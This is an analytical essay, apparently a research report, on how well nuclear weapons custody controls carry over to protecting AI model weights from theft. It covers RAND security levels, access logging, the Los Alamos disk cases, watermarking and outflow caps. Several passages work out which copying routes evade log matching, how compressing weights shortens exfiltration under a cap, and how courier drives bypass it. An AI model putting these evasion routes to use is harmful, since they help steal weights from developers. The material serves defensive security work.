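# Why nuclear custody is an imperfect model for protecting AI model weights

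## Nuclear custody, model weights and how to compare them

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone with the file that contains them and enough computing hardware can run the model. Companies publish the weights of some models and keep the weights of others, usually their most capable ones, on systems they control. People who want to prevent the theft of these unpublished weights often draw ideas from how the United States guards its nuclear weapons, since few objects are protected by more elaborate rules.

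Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, quote Jason Matheny, a former US deputy national security adviser, on the need to find "the permissive action link for AI". A permissive action link is a device in a nuclear weapon that blocks arming until someone enters the right code. Such a control may not work on a file, because a warhead is a heavy object in a guarded store, while weights are data that a company copies onto thousands of chips and reads constantly. Some nuclear controls also work for weights and others don't, and telling them apart takes some knowledge of both the nuclear rules and the places where weights go.

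### Nuclear surety and its four standards

The US nuclear community has no single agreed definition of "surety", but in practice the word covers everything that keeps nuclear weapons safe, secure and under control. The Department of Defense's current surety programme is governed by an instruction, *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024), which took effect on 17 December 2024. It applies to weapons in the department's custody, meaning the department is responsible for controlling them, for moving or transferring them, and for access to them.

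Under the instruction, safety is protection against the accidents and hazards of a weapon's surroundings. Security is protection against theft, loss of custody, sabotage and unauthorised access. Control covers the measures that prevent unauthorised use and that maintain or restore physical possession of a weapon. Officials must consider all three when deciding anything about one of them, because a weapon must always work when the president orders its use and must never detonate otherwise. Insiders call this the "always/never rule", and *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear matters, explains it. A lock that stops every thief but occasionally stops the crew breaks the "always" half of the rule.

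Four standards turn these aims into requirements:

1. A weapon in an accident or incident, or one that a crew jettisons, must not produce a nuclear yield.
2. Nobody may deliberately pre-arm, arm, launch or release a weapon without emergency war orders or the direction of competent authority.
3. None of those acts may happen by mistake, either in normal conditions or in credible abnormal ones.
4. Nobody may gain unauthorised access or take unauthorised action, "by physical or digital means", that could lead to the loss of a weapon or to its unauthorised arming, launch or release.

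The department defines "prevent", the verb at the head of each standard, as minimising the possibility of an event, and says the word does not imply absolute assurance. For accidents, the handbook chapter requires the chance of a premature detonation to stay below one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and below one in a million for each credible accident. It gives no such number for theft, so a proposal to guard weights "to nuclear standards" doesn't specify a measured level of protection against thieves.

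The fourth standard is the most relevant to model weights, and its wording is new. The US Air Force's *Nuclear Surety* (2020) still gave it as one short line, "Ensure adequate security of nuclear weapons." The Department of Defense's *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards* quotes Deborah Rosenblum, a senior acquisition official, as saying that the standards had not changed in substance since 1960. The department attributed the revision to its growing reliance on digital technology as it modernises Cold War weapon systems.

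However, the change to the standards takes effect only after the department publishes implementing rules and the military services revise their own. Until then, the existing rules stay in force. The implementing manual cited in the instruction dates from January 2014, with later amendments. Anyone using the digital clause as evidence of what nuclear units now do should first check whether the implementing rules have changed.

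The clause is also narrower than it looks. The instruction's glossary still defines "access" as being close enough to a weapon to tamper with it or damage it, and "digital means" as logical access to the computers, software and interfaces around a weapon. The worry is that someone could reach a weapon through its electronics, and the resulting harm would still be the loss or use of a physical object. With model weights, the digital object is the asset, so a thief who reads all of it has already succeeded.

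### What weights are and where they go

A model consists of an architecture, which fixes the sequence of calculations, and a very large set of values that training adjusts. The US research organisation RAND (2024) calls all of these learned values "weights" in its report on securing them, which later proposals repeatedly cite. To answer a request, chips use the weights again to calculate each fragment of output.

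Stealing the weights spares a thief most of the expense of building the model. RAND cites training costs of a reported $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To run the stolen model, the thief needs only computing power and the model's architecture. RAND put the cost of computing power at under half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments) in 2024. The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and a thief might infer it from them anyway. The developer's safeguards offer little protection after a theft. Many of them are in the weights, as *AI Security Priorities* notes, and a thief could remove them and pass the model on. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) reports that Microsoft and NVIDIA make the same point about published weights, which any holder can alter to weaken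 or remove a model's safety behaviour.

Weights exist from the first day of training. Over weeks or months, thousands of accelerators (specialised AI chips) adjust them, and the software periodically saves the current state to disk as a checkpoint so that training can resume after a crash. A long run can leave many checkpoints, and a late one is nearly as useful to a thief as the finished model.

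The developer then stores the finished version, typically as a set of large files with backups. At its second security level and above, RAND recommends keeping weights only on servers and holding the encryption keys in a dedicated management system. A thief who takes an encrypted file cannot use it without the key. Weights most resemble a warhead in a vault at this stage, because nobody needs to open the files while they are in storage.

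However, a model can't run while its weights are encrypted. Software copies the files across a network to the machines that will run the model, decrypts them at some point in the process, and loads the weights into accelerator memory. The original files stay in storage, so loading always creates another copy.

A running copy of a model is one complete set of weights loaded in accelerator memory and answering requests. RAND distinguishes three settings for running copies. A company can serve the model to its own staff, serve it to customers over the internet, or let a separate organisation run it on that organisation's premises. The third setting gives the other organisation custody of the weights.

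Fine-tuning adapts a model to a particular task by training it further on a smaller body of data. It starts from the existing weights and produces a new file about as sensitive as the original. The number of copies therefore grows at nearly every stage of a model's life. RAND warns that a thief needs only one less protected copy, even where security is otherwise comprehensive.

### RAND's security levels and the SL5 draft

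RAND sorts defences by the attacker they should stop. Security Level 1 (SL1) should thwart amateurs, SL2 most opportunistic professionals, and SL3 criminal syndicates and insiders. SL4 should hold against most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions, and SL5 against most of the top-priority operations of the very best of them. RAND lists measures for each level, drawing on interviews with 32 experts and an inventory of 38 ways to attack. It offers the lists for calibration, not as a complete standard or a compliance regime. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but much less on SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state operation. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible. Nevo, who co-wrote the RAND report, has since called for a national effort to reach it (*A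 Sprint Toward Security Level 5*).

The most detailed attempt to specify that level is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft published in March 2026 by the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with AI companies and government specialists. It plans for an adversary with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The task force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, so this first version concentrates on what takes longest, such as buildings and chips. Training, serving, fine-tuning and research on a model's inner workings would take place in weight enclaves, isolated parts of an already isolated network that hold the only systems with direct access to the weights. The draft leaves some large questions open, including whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help.

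### Two comparisons that share a name

"AI is like nuclear weapons" can mean two different things. It can be a claim about custody, that a company should guard its model weights the way the military guards a warhead. It can also be a claim about non-proliferation, that governments should treat AI technology as a whole the way they treat nuclear technology, with treaties, inspections and limits on trade.

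OpenAI's Sam Altman and UN Secretary-General António Guterres have both proposed an AI agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that governments should track AI chips much as they control fissile material, and keep weights from rogue actors as they do other sensitive information. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a counterpart to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as well as one to the IAEA, and refers to RAND's security levels when discussing the rules national regulators might set.

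Critics argue that nuclear technology and AI differ too much. Horowitz and Kahn (2025) argue in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* that AI is a general-purpose technology with no input as easy to withhold as plutonium or enriched uranium. Its strategic value also rises gradually, whereas even one old bomb changes a country's standing. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, stress that nuclear materials, unlike software, leave measurable traces for inspectors to find. Klyman and Piliero add that cross-border transfers of reactors, fuel or centrifuges are relatively easy to notice, while little can stop a model from spreading once its developer has released it. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, finds the comparison helpful to the extent that it warns against giving single individuals enormous responsibility.

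Most of these objections don't apply to custody. Even if AI has uses in every industry and dozens of firms build it, that doesn't determine whether one firm can stop outsiders from copying a file. Two of the objections do apply. The lack of a physical trace hampers guards as much as inspectors. Companies also have good reason to make their trained models widely available, as Horowitz and Kahn point out, which is a reason not to lock them away.

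A comparison can also be useful where it fails, because it can show that a successful nuclear policy probably won't work for AI, and why. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and found that much of their value did not depend on the two technologies being alike. The most promising way to use the custody comparison is to learn where it fails and why.

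Nuclear secrets can be copied as easily as weights, and the nuclear world has a poor record of protecting them. Hatz summarises work by the philosopher Toby Ord on how Soviet spies undermined the security of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. Designers of weight security already borrow from the rules for both secrets and warheads. The SL5 draft adapts construction requirements for facilities that hold compartmented intelligence, and RAND's fifth level asks for protection equivalent to that of Top Secret material. The comparison with secrets is also imperfect, because a stolen bomb design still requires plutonium, while stolen weights require only chips that many organisations already own.

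### Four facts behind nuclear custody

Nuclear custody works as well as it does partly because a warhead can be in only one place at a time. If one is stolen, custodians can count their weapons and notice the gap. The department's security policy has two tenets, to deny unauthorised access and, failing that, to take any action necessary to regain control at once. The weapons agencies also maintain measures for recovering lost or stolen weapons. The second tenet makes sense only for an object like a warhead, because getting it back ends the thief's possession of it.

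A warhead can also stay locked away for almost its entire life, because it serves its purpose by being ready for an order that may never come. The Air Force tells commanders to limit the time that weapons spend outside dedicated protection facilities, and warns that they are most vulnerable in transit or when deployed for use. Model weights are useful only while deployed, when they are similarly exposed.

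Nuclear custody is also designed for human handlers. The two-person rule, which lets nobody act alone on a weapon, depends on having a person at each point of access whom a second person can watch. Personnel screening, which includes a background investigation, medical evaluation, review of personnel files and interview, likewise depends on having a person to screen. When software moves model weights, there may be nobody to watch or interview.

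Finally, nuclear custodians access weapons rarely. The department doesn't state this as a principle, but it can be inferred from how the rules work. Every operation follows an approved procedure, and the people, equipment and software involved must be certified beforehand. Requiring two qualified people at every access is practical when accesses are few and planned, but much harder when there are thousands a day.

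The four facts are simplifications for nuclear weapons too. Missile crews live for long stretches next to weapons on alert, and the fourth standard has new wording because software is now close to the weapons. But the facts hold well enough for the controls to rely on them.

### A test for each control

Whether a nuclear custody control carries over to model weights depends on which physical fact makes it work and whether weights share that fact. If they don't, the control carries over only if something else can serve the same purpose.

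Staff screening works because people with access may be open to bribery or coercion, or may hold a grudge, and investigators can sometimes find out. The same is true of engineers at an AI company, so screening carries over with its ordinary weaknesses. Fences and vault doors carry over only in part. They give guards time to arrive, because an intruder has to cross ground and carry something heavy away. Moving data also takes time, though usually much less, and a limit on outgoing traffic could lengthen it. Counting the stockpile doesn't carry over, because nothing is missing after a file is copied. A replacement would have to detect the copying itself. Finding substitutes usually takes the most work, because each has its own ways of failing.

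There is little evidence from experience about how well controls protect model weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, nobody had publicly documented a confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025, although RAND counts at least one leading model, and arguably two, that leaked irreversibly. The absence of confirmed thefts is weak evidence of safety, because a successful copy may go unnoticed. Security also varies across the industry, and some developers have made no public commitments about it. Controls for weights therefore have to be judged mostly on how they work.

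### The example fleet

Whether a control is workable often depends on how large the file is, how many copies exist and how often they move. The fleet below is invented, and its numbers are round so that anyone can redo the sums.

| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (individual weights) | 1 trillion | assumption |
| Storage per parameter | 2 bytes | assumption |
| Size of the model | 2 terabytes | 1 trillion × 2 bytes |
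| Accelerators per running copy | 16, with 192 gigabytes of memory each | assumption |
| Memory per running copy | 3,072 gigabytes | 16 × 192 |
| Weights on each accelerator | 125 gigabytes | 2,000 ÷ 16 |
| Accelerators in the fleet | 16,000 | assumption |
| Running copies | 1,000 | 16,000 ÷ 16 |
| Loads per copy per day | 2 | assumption |
| Weight loads per day | 2,000 | 1,000 × 2 |
| Data moved by loading per day | 4 petabytes | 2,000 × 2 terabytes |

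The weights fill about two-thirds of each copy's memory, and the rest holds working data for requests in progress. Copies need reloading because machines fail, engineers update the software, and operators shift hardware from one model to another as demand changes. At 2,000 loads a day, a complete set of weights is copied from storage to the chips about every 43 seconds.

The model's size is plausible and perhaps modest compared with published figures. In 2024, RAND already put the size of frontier models in the terabytes and expected them to grow substantially. The 16 accelerators per copy look low compared with the one recent recommendation available. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the open-weight model Kimi K3, recommends linked groups of 64 or more. At 64 per copy, the same 16,000 accelerators would hold 250 copies and need 500 loads a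 day, but all 16,000 would still have readable weights in memory.

The 1,000 copies and two daily reloads are not based on published figures, and real numbers would be better. The conclusions do not depend much on the exact values, since a fleet with a tenth as many copies would still load its weights 200 times a day, or about once every seven minutes.

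## Detecting a theft when nothing goes missing

A stolen warhead is missing from the next count, so the theft can stay hidden no longer than the interval between counts. Its custodians then know which object to search for and have a chance of recovering it.

US rules require preparation for that search. The Department of Energy's *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (2026), an order approved on 5 August, applies to the laboratories and plants that design, build and maintain the weapons. It requires measures that help with "recapture" (regaining control of a weapon still on a departmental site) and "recovery" (regaining control after the weapon has left). It also calls for research into technology for both. The order sets no interval between counts, so the longest a loss could go unnoticed depends on other rules and on whether staff follow them.

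### Forty warheads and forty files

If someone steals one warhead from a store of 40, 39 remain. Suppose an AI company keeps a register of 40 weight files, including finished models, checkpoints and backups. If someone copies one of them, all 40 are still in place. An inspector could also compare each file's hash, a short fingerprint calculated from its contents, with the hash in the register, and all 40 would match. The inspector would then know that nobody had altered or deleted a file, but not whether anybody had copied one.

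A missing warhead stays missing, so custodians who overlook the gap at one count can notice it at the next. Copying model weights leaves evidence only in whatever records the systems make during the copying. If nobody reads those records, later inspections of the files will not reveal the theft.

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) presents a simple model of an attacker who sends weights out over the network and succeeds once the whole model is out. It assumes that a careful attacker has a 0.1% chance of being detected on each day of the attack, a figure nobody has measured. At that rate, a 30-day theft has a 97% chance of finishing unnoticed, and a year-long theft has a 69% chance. Whatever the true rate, the chance of catching the thief in the act stops growing once the copying ends.

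Recapture has a partial counterpart for weights. If a thief has gathered the data on a machine inside the company's network but hasn't yet sent it out, defenders can isolate the machine and delete the copy, though they have to be confident that it was the only one. Nuclear planners once relied on something similar. In testimony printed in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *A Review of Security Initiatives at DOE Nuclear Facilities* (2005), Linton Brooks, then head of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the department's weapons work, said that before September 2001 planners expected attackers to steal a weapon, and guards could defeat them by trapping them in the vault. Afterwards, planners assumed attackers were willing to die there, and switched to denying them any access. A thief with an open network connection can't be trapped in the same way, so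 denying access to weights matters from the start.

A developer can do something equivalent to recovering stolen nuclear material only if the thief took an encrypted file without its key. The developer can then re-encrypt its own files under a new key and destroy every copy of the old key, which makes the stolen file useless. Seizing a computer that holds the stolen file is much less useful, because the thief may have made other copies.

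### What access logs can and cannot show

Copying model weights doesn't change the files, so evidence of copying has to come from records of who read them. A storage system can log each read, with the account, machine, file, time and amount of data.

The simplest way to use a log is to look for unusual volume, but in the example fleet this would not reveal the theft of a single copy. Normal loading reads 4 petabytes a day, and one stolen copy adds 2 terabytes, or 0.05%. If loads happened independently at an average of 2,000 a day, the standard deviation would be the square root of 2,000, or about 45 loads. A thief would have to take around 90 copies in a day, or two standard deviations, before the total looked odd. Real fleets probably vary more than this, since a software update can restart many machines at once.

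A better way to detect theft is to match each read of the weights to a reason for it. Every load should correspond to the scheduled start of a copy of the model on a known machine, so a read with no matching job is suspicious however small it is. This is the closest equivalent to counting nuclear material, but it depends on good records. If one legitimate load in 1,000 failed to match because of a crashed job or a missing entry, staff handling 2,000 loads a day would face two false alarms daily. Staff who expect every mismatch to be a clerical error would probably dismiss a real theft as another one.

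Matching also catches only some thefts, depending on where the thief makes the copy:

| Where the thief copies the weights | What the storage log shows | Would matching reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| An archive that nobody has opened for months | One isolated read | Yes, and even a volume alarm might |
| Live storage, outside any scheduled job | One read among 2,001 | Yes, if the job records are accurate |
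| Live storage, through a hijacked job | One expected read | No |
| The memory of a machine already running the model | No extra read | No |
| The output of an approved backup or conversion | A read of the new file, if anyone logs it | Only if the new file is in the register |

The last row is a problem for any company that makes many authorized copies. Besides checkpoints and backups, engineers produce compressed versions that are cheaper to run. Brown and colleagues note that companies commonly serve models at half or a quarter of their original size. In the example fleet, a nightly backup would read 2 terabytes, the same amount a thief would. A quarter-size version would be a 500-gigabyte file with a different hash, so a search for the original's hash would miss it. The register therefore has to include every derived file and the name of whoever approved it. Each new category of approved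 copy also gives a thief another kind of activity to hide among.

A log also can't show what happened after a permitted read, or whether the person using an account was its owner. A thief with administrator rights may be able to delete entries, so the log should go to a separate system that the storage administrators can't change. Monitoring the machines that run the model can catch some of what the log misses. Brown and colleagues point out that these machines do one predictable job and produce output in a consistent format, which makes unusual traffic easier to spot. But their workload varies so much with customers' requests that an attacker's activity could look like a busy period.

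Some theft doesn't touch the weight file. Customers can train an imitation on a model's answers, and the logs would show only ordinary use. Brown and colleagues say that these imitations typically perform significantly worse than the original, so protecting the file is no less important.

### The Los Alamos disks

Nuclear institutions have tried to guard data with the methods they use for physical objects. The best-documented results come from Los Alamos National Laboratory, a nuclear weapons design lab in New Mexico that had two cases of missing disks, in 2000 and 2004.

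Howard Baker and Lee Hamilton, both former members of Congress, reviewed the first case for the president. Their report, *Science and Security in the Service of the Nation* (2000), describes two missing hard drives, each about the size of a deck of cards. The drives belonged to a team that disables nuclear devices in emergencies, and held information that could help a hostile group or country build a weapon. On 7 May 2000, as a wildfire approached, team members went to move their equipment out of the vault and found the drives gone.

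The laboratory's director, John Browne, described what followed in testimony to the Senate. The team members took two backup drives instead and told no senior manager. In *Security Issues at Los Alamos National Laboratory*, Browne (2000) acknowledged that he heard about the loss on 1 June, although staff should have reported it within eight hours. The last formal check of the drives had been in early January. Baker and Hamilton concluded that no one had accounted for the drives for at least six weeks and quite possibly five months. Regular counts limit how long a loss goes undiscovered only if staff carry them out and report what they find.

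The vault's records were little help. Twenty-six people could enter alone and another 57 with an escort, and no rule required staff to log each visit. Staff had to record a removal only when the material left all three layers of protection around it. Until the early 1990s, the government had required every secret document to have a unique number and be inventoried regularly. Browne testified that inventories took more resources as the number of documents grew, and in 1992 the government dropped the requirement for secret nuclear weapons data. An AI company that tries to register every checkpoint may face the same pressure.

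The laboratory's security staff conducted 200 interviews with 85 people and searched safes, vaults and offices. On 16 June, searchers found the drives behind a photocopier, in an area that had already been searched more than once. Finding a missing warhead would have resolved the loss, but finding the drives left open whether the data had been copied. Baker and Hamilton could not establish what had happened to the drives while they were missing. The Los Angeles Times (2000) reported that experts examining them had so far found no sign of copying by outsiders. Route Fifty's *Hard drives probably disappeared in March, FBI says* (2000) reports that Browne admitted one of the 26 could have taken the drives home and copied them without anyone knowing. He added that recent restrictions on downloading had made copying on site impossible.

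Browne responded with shorter access lists, fuller logging of vault visits and bar codes on high-capacity storage media. Four years later, in July 2004, bar codes were involved in the opposite mistake. The laboratory could not find two classified disks, and a laser accident had partially blinded a student in the same period. The new director, Pete Nanos, suspended nearly all work on 16 July. Three investigations, including one by the FBI, eventually concluded that the disks had never existed.

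The Associated Press' *Critical Los Alamos Security Report Released* (2005) cites the Energy Department's finding that the disks had bar codes on record but had never existed. Nanos told a House hearing that the inventory sheet was signed although no inventory had taken place, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Los Alamos Shutdown Costly*. The laboratory dismissed the two employees involved.

The shutdown was expensive, but its exact cost is unknown. *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005), a study by Congress's audit agency, GAO, compares the laboratory's estimate of $121 million with the NNSA's upper limit of $370 million. GAO considered neither accurate because the laboratory had not recorded how much time employees spent on the shutdown. The total also includes safety reviews unrelated to the disks. Most of the riskiest activities, including work with classified disks, resumed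 only between October 2004 and February 2005. The Energy Department also cut the University of California's fee for managing the laboratory by $5.1 million, the Los Angeles Times (2005) reported.

A false entry in a weight register could cause similar disruption. If an engineer deletes a checkpoint without updating the register, or a failed job registers a file that it never wrote, the company will appear to have lost a file. It needs a way to tell quickly whether the file ever existed, such as a record the storage system creates automatically after a successful write.

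After 2004 the department put classified disks into central lending libraries, with formal checkout and full-time custodians. It also reduced their number. Brooks testified that Los Alamos went from over 90,000 registered disks and drives in January 2004 to about 23,000 in September. GAO gives different figures, saying that by March 2005 the laboratory had destroyed about 15,000 and moved the remaining 20,000 into 20 central vaults. In the longer term, the department planned to eliminate disks and have scientists work on data held on central servers, from desktop machines with no means of removing it. It would then rely less on counting portable objects and more on making data hard to copy.

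The changes did not end the problem. On 17 October 2006, police answered a call at the home of a former employee of a Los Alamos subcontractor. Friedman, then the Energy Department's inspector general, reported that a search of the home turned up a flash drive with apparent images of classified documents and several hundred pages that seemed to come from the laboratory. GAO's *Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2008) confirms that a contract employee had unlawfully removed classified information. The laboratory had never registered the flash drive, so a check of its libraries could not have shown it as missing. The case came to light through the police call.

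### Leaks of model weights

Model weights have leaked publicly at least twice. Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week somebody had posted it for anyone to download. In January 2024 Arthur Mensch, head of the French developer Mistral, said that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed version of one of Mistral's older models. In both cases the developer had given the weights to outsiders, and the leak became known because the model appeared online. There is no public account of either developer discovering the leak through its own inventory or logs.

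These cases are a biased sample, because people who publish a model reveal that they have it, while an intelligence service that wants to use one has reason to hide that it does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed thefts, but it covers only the period up to December 2025. The record is best read as evidence that copies held by outsiders can leak, with almost no bearing on how often states steal weights.

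### Tracing a stolen model

A developer can prepare for a leak by putting a forensic watermark in each copy of the weights. This is a hidden pattern of small changes that identifies where the copy came from. Mensch said the leaked Mistral model carried a watermark. Customers who know their copy is marked have a reason to guard it.

Brown and colleagues tested a mark that records the time and origin of a copy, such as the data centre or server, in 128 bits. They added an error-correcting code, so that a few damaged bits don't spoil the message, and distributed the result over randomly chosen weights in one layer. Each chosen weight changes by 6σ/√R, where σ is the spread of the layer's weights and R is the number of weights that carry the mark. If a million weights carry it, each changes by 0.6% of σ.

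A developer who knows which weights were marked, and whether each was shifted up or down, can read the mark by adding those weights together with matching signs. The R changes of 6σ/√R each add up to 6σ√R, while the ordinary values mostly cancel and leave a random total of about σ√R. The signal is therefore about six times the noise. To help the mark survive further training, Brown and colleagues also steer it away from the direction in which training on a sample of text would push the weights.

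Marking the layer took 0.1 seconds on one accelerator. In the example fleet, marking one layer of similar size at each of 2,000 daily loads would take 200 seconds of chip time a day and give every running copy its own label. Each copy would then differ slightly from the registered file, so the system would have to check the file's hash before adding the mark.

The mark survived fine-tuning on 1.2 million tokens, with fewer than 3% of its raw bits wrong and the full message recovered. This was a mild test, because a thief who used the heavy compression described in the same paper would need to retrain the model on up to 1 billion tokens, more than 800 times as many, to restore it. The researchers did not test deliberate removal, and a thief with two differently marked copies could compare them to see which weights differ.

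Even a mark that nobody can remove has limited use. The developer must get hold of the stolen weights to read it, so it won't reveal a theft by a government that runs the model in secret. If the weights do turn up, investigators can use the mark to trace them to a server and a date, then check the logs if the company has kept them that long. The developer can then fix the weakness and may be able to sue someone or have them prosecuted, but the thief and everyone who downloaded the model still have working copies.

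### Whether protection is futile

Some critics think weights will always get out. In *"Securing Model Weights" considered pointless*, Muffett argues this from the history of Unix, an operating system whose source code belonged to the telephone company AT&T. Universities needed the code for research, so AT&T supplied it under severe legal restrictions, but people largely ignored these and passed copies around. By his account, this lasted from about 1975 to 1995, when Linux, a free alternative with public source code, became good enough to replace Unix. He sees the same pattern in failed attempts to control cryptography and music piracy. He considers RAND's recommendations sensible for a company's strategy documents but useless for frontier weights, and he thinks developers would do better to compete in the open.

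The Unix comparison fits some models better than others. Universities had to read the source code to do their work, whereas a customer who uses a model over the internet never needs the weights. Nevo says in AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) that most work in AI laboratories would not require direct read access to the full weights either. The comparison is much closer for weights that a developer hands to other organisations, as happened with LLaMA and the Mistral model. Nevo also gives the sceptics some support, saying that there is no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and be certain that nobody can extract its weights, whereas decades of trial and error have given cryptographers that kind of confidence in their keys.

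Muffett's other claim is that secrecy stops mattering once free equivalents exist. This is probably right in the long run, but it affects how long protection has to last. Suppose a rival could match a model through its own work in 12 months. Stealing the model on the first day would put the rival a year ahead of its own schedule, while stealing it after nine months would put it only three months ahead. If free models catch up faster, the developer needs to protect its model for less time.

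The disagreement then depends on how much harm a thief could do before free models catch up. Leaked source code and music mainly cost their owners money. A thief with a model that is very good at finding software flaws could do lasting damage in a few months, whereas without the theft, defenders could use those months to repair the flaws first. Someone who expects models to have no such abilities, or expects free models to gain them almost at once, has good reason to side with Muffett.

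Nuclear rules also treat delay as useful. The Department of Energy defines use control as measures that ensure authorised use while "precluding or delaying" an unauthorised detonation. A limit on outgoing traffic could delay the theft of weights, but the delay helps only if somebody is checking for the theft and has the authority to cut the connection.

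## Limiting how much data can leave

A file's size can slow a thief much as a warhead's mass does, because a network connection can carry only so much data each second. If a company permanently slows the connection out of the place where it keeps its weights, stealing them over that connection will take weeks or months, even if nobody is looking for the theft.

Most secrets are too small for a limit on outbound data to protect them. A customer list would pass through a slow connection in seconds. Model weights are unusual because they are huge, while most of what a company needs to send out is small. The example fleet's 2-terabyte model is as large as 670 million pages of plain text, at 3,000 characters a page.

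An outflow cap is a fixed limit on how much data can leave a protected zone in a given time. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) explain in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, no attacker can have stolen more than that over the network, whatever the method. The cap doesn't limit what someone can carry out on a drive.

Two terabytes is 16 trillion bits. Sending them takes 4.4 hours at 1 gigabit a second and 185 days at 1 megabit a second. If the company has a 1% chance each day of noticing the theft, the thief has a 0.99¹⁸⁵ chance, or 16%, of going unnoticed for all 185 days. The 1% is an assumption, and it is optimistic compared with the 0.1% that Brown and colleagues use. At 0.1%, the thief's chance would be 83%.

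### A cap built into hardware

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues uses an outflow cap as the backstop for every other defence, and the cap should hold "even if attempts go undetected". Hardware would limit how fast data can leave each weight enclave, the isolated zone for systems that work directly with the weights. An intruder with administrator rights could change a limit set in software, but couldn't make a slow physical line run faster. The draft gives no rate, so each company would choose one based on the size of its models and the attackers it expects.

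The draft states that this approach assumes the model is substantially larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary. Where that isn't true, the company needs other controls. The draft also suggests ways to keep it true. Engineers can put systems that need a lot of data inside the enclave, so that only their results leave. They can remove the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers. They can have the protected model write a plan for an experiment and let a less capable model outside carry it out.

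The cap doesn't slow the example fleet's 2,000 loads a day if the storage and the chips are in the same enclave, because the 4 petabytes those loads move each day never cross the boundary. But the cap has to apply to the enclave's shared exit rather than to each machine. If each of the 1,000 running copies had its own allowance of 1 megabit a second, a thief who controlled all of them could take a different thousandth of the file from each and finish in 4.4 hours. Allowances also add up across sites. If a company had five enclaves, each capped at 1 megabit a second, a thief who had entered all five could take the model in 37 days.

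### Sending weights by courier

Some legitimate transfers are too large for the cap. A company that finishes a new version of its model may want a copy at each of its sites, but a capped line would take 185 days to deliver one. Thiergart and colleagues require these copies to be moved on encrypted physical media, with physical safeguards in transit.

Shipping the weights on a physical drive gives people an object to guard. A drive is in one place at a time, couriers can sign for it, and the recipient will notice if it doesn't arrive. The trips would also be few enough to plan. A company that sends a new version to five sites every week would have five deliveries a week to supervise, so it could use the slow procedures of nuclear transport.

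A courier can copy a drive and still deliver it intact, so encrypting the drive matters more than escorting it. The key has to travel separately so that the company can destroy it if the drive goes missing.

The courier route is also the fastest way out of the enclave. A 2-terabyte drive that arrives within a day carries data at least 185 times faster than the 1-megabit-per-second line. An insider who can have one extra drive written, or send a drive and its key to the wrong address, bypasses the cap. The company should treat the machine that writes the drives as an exit for data, and count blank drives as well as full ones.

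### What Anthropic says it has deployed

In May 2025, Anthropic announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which limit outgoing traffic, among more than 100 security controls accompanying the release of Claude Opus 4. At that stage, the limits served partly to flag unusual outgoing volume so that security systems could block the traffic. Anthropic expected to lower the limits until it would be very difficult for a thief to copy the weights before someone noticed, even after breaking into much of the company's network. It also said the work had forced it to learn how data left its internal systems, which helped it detect and respond to attacks.

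In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic put these controls first in a list of ten notable protections for weights. It claimed only that they make the theft of "multi-terabyte" weights slower and easier to detect. The protections are not meant to stop state programmes that specifically target the company, or insiders with persistent access to systems that process weights. The SL5 cap is meant for those attackers. The list does not include a rate, so outsiders can't work out how long a theft would take.

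*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary of the next risk report on the security blog rud.is, says the outflow limits are still on the list. Anthropic had redacted caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying them, so the public can't tell whether the limits have exceptions.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, the company's own account of its security, describes a move towards isolation in its 19 October 2026 update. In May, the company doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments and run workloads in them, mainly to measure the loss in productivity, but had not added matching physical security. It now plans to run models in isolated environments "in the near future".

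### Leaving room for compression

A thief can compress the weights before sending them. In 2026, Brown and colleagues shrank a small model of 1.5 billion parameters by a factor of 16 with little loss of performance. If the same factor applied to the example model, the thief would need to send only 125 gigabytes. At 1 megabit a second, this would take 11.6 days instead of 185, and the chance of finishing unnoticed would rise from 16% to 89%.

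| Cap | Data out per day | Time to send 2 terabytes | Time to send 125 gigabytes | Chance that the smaller theft goes unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 10.8 terabytes | 4.4 hours | 17 minutes | nearly 100% |
| 1 megabit a second | 10.8 gigabytes | 185 days | 11.6 days | 89% |
| 100 kilobits a second | 1.1 gigabytes | 5.1 years | 116 days | 31% |
| 50 kilobits a second | 540 megabytes | 10.1 years | 231 days | 10% |

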